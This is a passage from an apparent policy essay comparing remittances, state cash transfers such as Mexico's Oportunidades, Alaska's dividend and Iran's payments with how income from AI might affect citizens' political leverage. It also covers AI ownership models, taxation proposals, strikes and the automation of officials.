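The surveys López García used also allow a direct comparison of remittances and state payments. Remittance recipients were 7.7 percentage points less likely than similar people to say they would vote, while being in Oportunidades made no detectable difference. An earlier experiment she cites found that Oportunidades raised turnout and the ruling party's vote in 2000, but other researchers have since found no effect.

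Her survey provides little evidence about people who received both kinds of money, because they made up only about 2% of its 2,431 respondents. The effect of remittances on their voting could have been anywhere from about 23 points more negative to 9 points less negative than for people who received only remittances. Turnout in Mexican municipalities is better evidence that state cash does not change the effect. The state payments were also smaller. The average family in the program got about $130 a month from the government, while the average remittance was $292.

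The source of people's income therefore seems to matter for their ties to the national government. State payments have raised support for the government or left it unchanged, and none of these studies found that the payments reduced turnout. The source matters less for people's ability to refuse a local politician's offer, since the Brazilian program appears to make refusing easier, much as remittances do.

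### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly all its residents since 1982. The state puts at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Permanent Fund, an investment fund. A formula in state law sets aside half of the fund's average earnings over five years for equal payments to residents. Jay Hammond, the governor who oversaw the fund's creation, hoped that residents who received dividends would stop politicians from wasting the fund's money.

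In 1999, Alaska's leaders asked voters whether the government could spend some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings, and about 83% said no. But the state constitution protects only the fund's principal, not its earnings. *Jay Hammond's curse* (Medred, 2016) quotes the first chairman of the fund's corporation, who wrote in 1993 that the use of the income was "completely up to the discretion of the Legislature".

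After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend had to compete for money in the budget like any other program. Legislators have since stopped following the dividend formula, though it remains in law. Fortune (2025) reports that most legislators consider the formula unaffordable and that the dividend is often one of the last items they settle in budget negotiations.

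| Year | Dividend under the formula | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2025 | About $3,900 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | About $3,800 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs |

The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The formula amounts for the later years come from Alaska Public Media (2025) and McCabe, a state representative who wanted the full payment in 2026. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the final amount for 2026.

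Alaskans openly opposed the cuts. *Dividend is vital to protection of Alaska's Permanent Fund* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) sets out the aims of the Permanent Fund Defenders, some of whose members had helped Hammond create the program. Kawasaki, Wielechowski and colleagues (2018) urged voters to elect leaders who would put the dividend in the constitution. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising a full dividend. When he cut state services in 2019, tens of thousands of people signed a petition to recall him. Voters wanted both the dividend and the services, but the state could no longer afford both without new taxes.

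The dividend is still politically hard to abolish. A House committee removed it from its first draft of the budget in February 2026 (KMXT, *The Alaska House's draft budget has no PFD. Here's what that means*, 2026), but the legislature later restored part of it. Public pressure has preserved the payment, but not at the level set by law.

The Center for Global Development, which has promoted similar payments elsewhere, thinks the dividend has helped make Alaskans unusually interested in the state's finances. This is plausible, because a $2,900 cut costs each resident as much as a $2,900 tax would, and everyone can see the cut. But the interest may be narrow, since residents can check the size of the dividend every September without knowing whether a road contract was honest. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, so it has tried only half of what Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian proposed.

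### Iran's monthly payments

Iran began a much larger payment in December 2010. Its government had long kept fuel, electricity and bread very cheap, which benefited rich families most because they used more fuel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government raised these prices sharply and paid nearly every household 455,000 rials a month per person, then worth about $45. It put the first payments into bank accounts before prices rose but let families withdraw the money only on the day of the increase, which met little unrest.

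The payments soon cost more than the higher prices brought in. When the next president, Hassan Rouhani, asked better-off Iranians to give up the money voluntarily in 2014, only a few million out of more than 70 million did. The government could still cut the payment without announcing a cut, because the amount was fixed in rials. At 20% inflation a year, a fixed payment loses half its value in about four years:

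1 ÷ 1.2⁴ ≈ 0.48

Iran's inflation was often higher than that, and by the end of the decade the payment had lost most of its value. Iranians had no single day on which to protest this loss, unlike Alaskans, who can protest when their legislature votes on the dividend. Promises of more money did not always win votes either. In the 2017 presidential election, Ebrahim Raisi offered to triple the payments to the poor, but Rouhani beat him easily.

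In November 2019 the Iranian government raised fuel prices again, increasing the price of gasoline by at least 50% overnight and promising to return the money to about 60 million people. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. This time the price rise came as a surprise, before any money had arrived, and inflation had already shown families that such payments could lose their value.

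There is little sign that the payment led Iranians to watch public money more closely. The amount did not depend on oil revenue, so a family could not use it to judge how much the government had earned or kept. Iran also excludes many opponents from elections, so people who did object had few safe ways to act.

### Why discretion creates patronage

Officials can use a payment to control people if they can decide which families get it. Suppose a family receives a payment worth b with probability p if it supports the ruling party and with probability q if it doesn't. If supporting the party costs the family c, perhaps because it prefers another one, it will give its support when

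(p − q) × b > c

Under a rule that ignores politics, p equals q and the left side is zero, however large the payment is. If a local official can raise the family's chance of payment from 60% to 90%, a $200 payment gives him $60 worth of influence, and a $1,000 payment gives him $300 worth. Discretion therefore becomes more dangerous as families rely more on the payment, and would be most dangerous for a household with no other income.

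An official can use this influence only if he can tell who supports the party. A secret ballot makes that difficult, but anyone can see who joins a march or hangs an opposition flag. Remittances protect people better than state income does, because officials usually cannot stop the money and a brother in Qatar is unlikely to cut off his family for going to a protest.

Officials have some discretion even over payments set by rules. They decide how strictly to enforce the conditions, and in Brazil they enforced them less strictly before elections in some municipalities whose mayors were allied with the president. Alaska has a clear rule that denies the dividend to some people convicted of crimes, and since September 2026 people whose convictions were overturned by a court have been able to ask for a review of the dividends they missed. But a government that made protest a crime could use the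 same rule to punish its opponents.

Rules about who gets the money also do not determine how much is paid. Alaska's legislature treats residents equally but pays them about a third of the amount set by the formula. Equal treatment keeps the legislature from using the payment to pressure a particular family, although the payment is still insecure for everyone. A constitutional guarantee, which Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian wanted and Alaska lacks, would give recipients a claim in court. That claim would protect them only to the extent that courts could make the government pay.

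## How income from AI would differ from remittances

As of 2026, no country depends on income from AI, and most people whose jobs AI might do still have them. Economists test policies against a hypothetical world in which AI does nearly all paid work.

### How far AI had replaced work by late 2026

A quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs lost because companies stopped hiring. Using a model, Goldman estimated that affected industries were losing a net 11,000 or so jobs a month as of June 2026, a very small number in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Employment in the kinds of construction that data centers need was 319,000 above trend, though that work ends when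 the buildings are finished.

Layoffs blamed on AI have not risen steadily either. US employers announced a record 38,579 in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, probably in a recession, because companies have tended to make automation layoffs during downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Drago and Laine expect the same timing.

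Young people may already be losing work to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than would be expected from past trends and employment in less exposed jobs. The gap had been about 15% a year earlier and came mostly from reduced hiring, according to 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

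Labor's share of US business income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It had been 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*).

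The fall in American workers' share of income looks like the shift Drago and Laine fear, but AI probably explains little of it so far. The economist Gregory Daco said the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Others point to workers' weaker bargaining power or to changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

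### Four ways to own AI

If AI replaced most work, the politics would depend heavily on who owned the AI. The table compares remittances with four possible arrangements. A real country would probably mix them.

| Arrangement | Who receives the money first | Who can tax it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few domestic owners | AI companies and their shareholders | The home government | The owners |
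| Broad ownership by households | Companies, then households through dividends | The home government, on profits, dividends or spending | Company boards, or a government that can freeze accounts |
| State ownership, or taxes that fund payments | The state, or companies and then the state | The home government | The home government |
| Foreign owners, little local income | Foreign companies | Mainly the owners' government; the local government can tax local sales | Foreign companies and their governments |
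| Remittances | Households | The host government, on wages and transfers; the home government, on spending | The migrant or the host government |

### A few domestic owners

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. In a speech summarized in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said that AI could become cheap and its gains could spread widely if AI companies keep competing, but that most of the gains could go to the owners of a handful of companies if those companies win. He also said competition had kept access to AI relatively broad, according to the news agency IANS (2026).

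The home government could tax the winners, but some taxes would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return, the profit needed to persuade someone to invest, from rent, any profit above that. Suppose investors would build a data center for an 8% return and it earns 30%. A government could take most of the extra 22 points without discouraging them, but taxing the first 8 points would mean fewer data centers. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a very high profit may be the reward for taking a risk that lost most investors money.

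A tax on spending would collect little of this income. Under a 25% sales tax, a worker who spends all of a $50,000 income pays $10,000 in tax, or 20% of that income. An owner who receives $1 billion and buys goods priced at $20 million before tax pays $5 million in tax, or 0.5%.

Owners can also threaten to invest elsewhere. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that countries competing for AI investment would be unlikely to prioritize redistribution. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in The Argument about automation and poor countries, is more hopeful about rich democracies, arguing that politicians there have strong electoral reasons to share the gains. Remittance research can't settle this disagreement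 because it studies money that reaches many ordinary families.

### Shares for every household

Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, a plan to give everyone shares in AI companies. It is the closest of the four arrangements to remittances, since each family would have an income that no local employer or party agent controlled. It also works as insurance, because the shares should pay more if AI replaces people's jobs. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but people still have wages.

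At a return of 4% a year, a household would need $1.25 million in shares to replace a $50,000 wage. No government could buy that much for everyone today, so the plan depends on acquiring shares early and letting them grow. Korinek and Lockwood therefore list it among the measures to take before AI displaces most workers.

Households given shares in AI companies could also lose the income from them. A family might sell its shares to pay a hospital bill and have no dividends ten years later. The government could forbid sales, but it would then have to hold or monitor everyone's shares, which would make them easier to freeze. Company boards could also reinvest profits instead of paying dividends. Shareholders can vote against a board, but a fund manager usually votes on behalf of small investors, and if the state ran the fund, this would be close to state ownership.

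### Taxes and payments through the state

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) calls labor economically redundant when the machines that replace it cost less than a person needs to survive. If someone needs $20 a day to live and a machine does the same work for $15, no competitive employer will pay a living wage. A few "nostalgic" jobs might remain because customers want a human even when a machine would be cheaper and better.

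Well before that point, Korinek and Juelfs think society should begin to phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. They favor an unconditional basic income over payments that require work because, once nearly everyone needs support, choosing recipients saves little money. An unconditional payment would also give local officials less power to choose who gets paid in exchange for political support.

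The government would need new taxes to fund it. A formula from Korinek and Lockwood, which *Position* reproduces in its case for taxing AI output, gives the most that a tax on labor can raise as a share of GDP:

s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here, s is labor's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 42% of GDP when labor's share is 53%, but only about 5% when labor's share is 5%. Real governments raise much less than the maximum, but their tax base would shrink too.

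Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend changing taxes in two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so the government should rely on consumption taxes. These could include a token tax, a charge on the text or images that AI systems generate. It should apply only to final customers, because taxing AI that businesses use in production would make the economy less efficient. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) agrees that consumption taxes would probably work during the transition, but warns that they generally fall hardest on the poor.

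Consumption taxes also raise a political problem that these economists do not discuss. When a Nepali family receives 100 from Qatar and pays 20 of it in sales tax, the government gains 20. If the government instead pays the family 100 and collects 20 back, it has spent 80 and would save money by stopping the payment. A government that supported its citizens directly would therefore lack the financial interest in their spending that Nepal's government has. Income from household-owned shares would preserve that interest, because the money would not come from the treasury.

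In the second stage, AI systems or their very rich owners reinvest most of what AI produces, and human consumption becomes too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to raise enough revenue. At that point, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4% a year.

Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to keep growing. If people want their consumption to be more even over time, the best rate in the model is about 11%, which gives them 13.2 now and leaves 106.8. The model assumes that the government acts only in people's interest and that the AI's owner cannot evade the tax. Either assumption could fail if people could no longer put pressure on the government and the owner.

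States could own AI instead of taxing it, for example through a sovereign wealth fund. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would give the public part ownership of AI companies. The state would share in future profits without passing a new tax. It would also have a reason to protect those profits when it regulated the companies or dealt with their competitors.

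### Foreign owners and countries with no claim

A country that neither owns AI nor taxes its owners would be in the weakest position. Most countries that grew rich after Britain began with labor-intensive factories, especially textile mills, and sold the products to richer countries. The Argument points out that this route works only while cheap labor is worth something to foreign customers. Those customers have no personal ties to the factory workers, so the trade will go to robots as soon as robots are cheaper.

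That may take longer than the essay implies. A reader reasonably asked what evidence there was that a robot would undercut a textile worker in a poor country, since a machine that costs less than a German worker may still cost more than a Bangladeshi worker. The essay also accepts that cheap AI could help poor countries build industries for their own markets and improve their schools and health care.

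If foreign companies did take most of the income, people elsewhere could ask for a share but would lack the power that voters in the companies' home countries have to demand one. There is little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. *The Intelligence Curse* likewise predicts that states will find it difficult to extend a basic income to non-citizens. Companies could include people abroad in windfall clauses, which are voluntary commitments to share exceptional profits, but those people would have little power to enforce them.

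The local government could still tax residents' spending on AI services, if residents had money to spend. It could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, but few poor countries could buy enough. At a 4% return, Nepal would need a fund worth about eight times its GDP to earn as much as it now receives in remittances.

Minerals and land would remain valuable. The Argument raises the concern that a company could extract minerals with almost no local workers and would need only legal permission, which the recognized government would sell. The government would then receive the money first, as in an oil state, and anyone who seized power in a coup could take control of that income. Foreign ownership of AI could therefore bring back this arrangement, which remittances avoid.

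### Income that nobody in the family earns

A migrant works for the money he sends home and knows what his family needs, so he can work overtime and send more when his mother falls ill. An AI dividend would increase when she fell ill only if its rules provided for that.

In the Indian experiment, only the people who earned the money turned against redistribution, so support for redistribution might be stronger if income came from AI and nobody earned it. But politicians could more easily present AI income as a gift, and recipients in Uruguay did reward the government that began paying them.

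Work also brings people together. Korinek and Juelfs mention social connections and political stability among work's possible benefits to society, though they expect that people could eventually find better ways to provide them. Households with dividends but no workplace would have to organize somewhere else, though they would have more time to do so. Drago and Laine suggest that people without jobs might spend all their time on politics. Muhammed in Jordan became an organizer once his uncle's money gave him time, but the day laborers he organized could still withhold their work.

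### Strikes that no longer hurt anyone

Remittances can help people strike for longer. AI income could do that too, but AI might also remove the cost of a strike to the employer.

If a strike costs a company $1 million a day and meeting the workers' demands would cost $30 million, workers who can hold out for more than 30 days give the company a reason to settle. If AI can do 90% of their work, the strike costs $100,000 a day, and they would have to hold out for more than 300 days. If AI can do all of it, the company has no financial reason to settle, however long the strike lasts.

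People from remittance-dependent countries have always had work that someone needed them to do, at home or abroad. Tonga's government needed the teachers and nurses who went on strike in 2005, and Russian employers need Tajik migrants. If AI did both kinds of work, neither the people at home nor their relatives abroad would gain bargaining power by refusing to work.

A few groups might keep their power for longer. The technicians who run power stations and data centers could stop much of the economy if AI still needed them. But they would be a small, unusually well-paid group and might not use that power to help anyone else. Consumers could boycott an AI company, but this would do little harm to one that sold mainly to other companies or reinvested what it produced.

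### Fewer officials, police and soldiers

Every government in the remittance studies relied on people to enforce its decisions. AI officials and weapons could change that, though some of the effects might not favor the ruler.

An automated ministry would have fewer jobs to give to party loyalists, who now fill much of Nepal's state. A well-designed system would also issue travel papers without the bribes that airport officers in Kathmandu reportedly demanded. But automation would also remove officials who might leak a document or refuse an illegal order. Whoever controlled the system's instructions could change thousands of decisions at once.

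*The Intelligence Curse* identifies two ways that using AI in the army could affect the risk of a coup. A coup could become easier because fewer people would have to agree before the army acted. But developers could also reduce the risk by programming the software to restrict who may give orders, for example by requiring a court or parliament to approve the use of force against citizens. These restrictions would not constrain a ruler who could rewrite the software alone.

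Neither outcome has a precedent among the remittance-dependent countries. Tajikistan shows that soldiers can keep obeying a ruler for decades, so a ruler who needs soldiers will not necessarily show restraint. But President Rahmon still has to keep his soldiers loyal, while a ruler with an autonomous force would have to maintain it and keep its software secure.

### What AI could do to remittances

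AI could also end remittances. Builders, cleaners and farm workers earn much of this money, but robots may take longer to replace them than software takes to replace office workers. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman sees AI reducing employment mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

Remittances to Nepal and Mexico were at record levels in 2026, so AI has done them no obvious damage so far. But employers usually cut hiring first, as they seem to have done with young Americans, and remittance totals would fall only later. New approvals for Nepalis to work in the Gulf have dropped recently, but the drop followed the start of the war with Iran, so it is not good evidence of an AI effect.

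Migrants could lose jobs that AI cannot do. If AI displaced office workers in rich countries, some would look for manual work, and employers would have less need to recruit abroad. According to The Argument, this could weaken support for immigration even before robots improved. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider manual jobs, and suggests that this could happen soon. The host country would collect the tax, but many of the families losing remittances would live elsewhere.

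A relative working abroad can support a family through a recession at home. AI could remove that protection if it replaced workers in both countries, because the relative might lose his job at the same time as his family lost theirs.

Migrants who have settled permanently would be better placed than those on temporary visas. If New Zealand, Australia and the United States paid their citizens or permanent residents a share of AI income, Tongans who have settled there could keep sending money home even without a job. Nepalis in Qatar hold temporary visas and would have no claim to such payments. If Qatari employers no longer needed them, they would have to go home.
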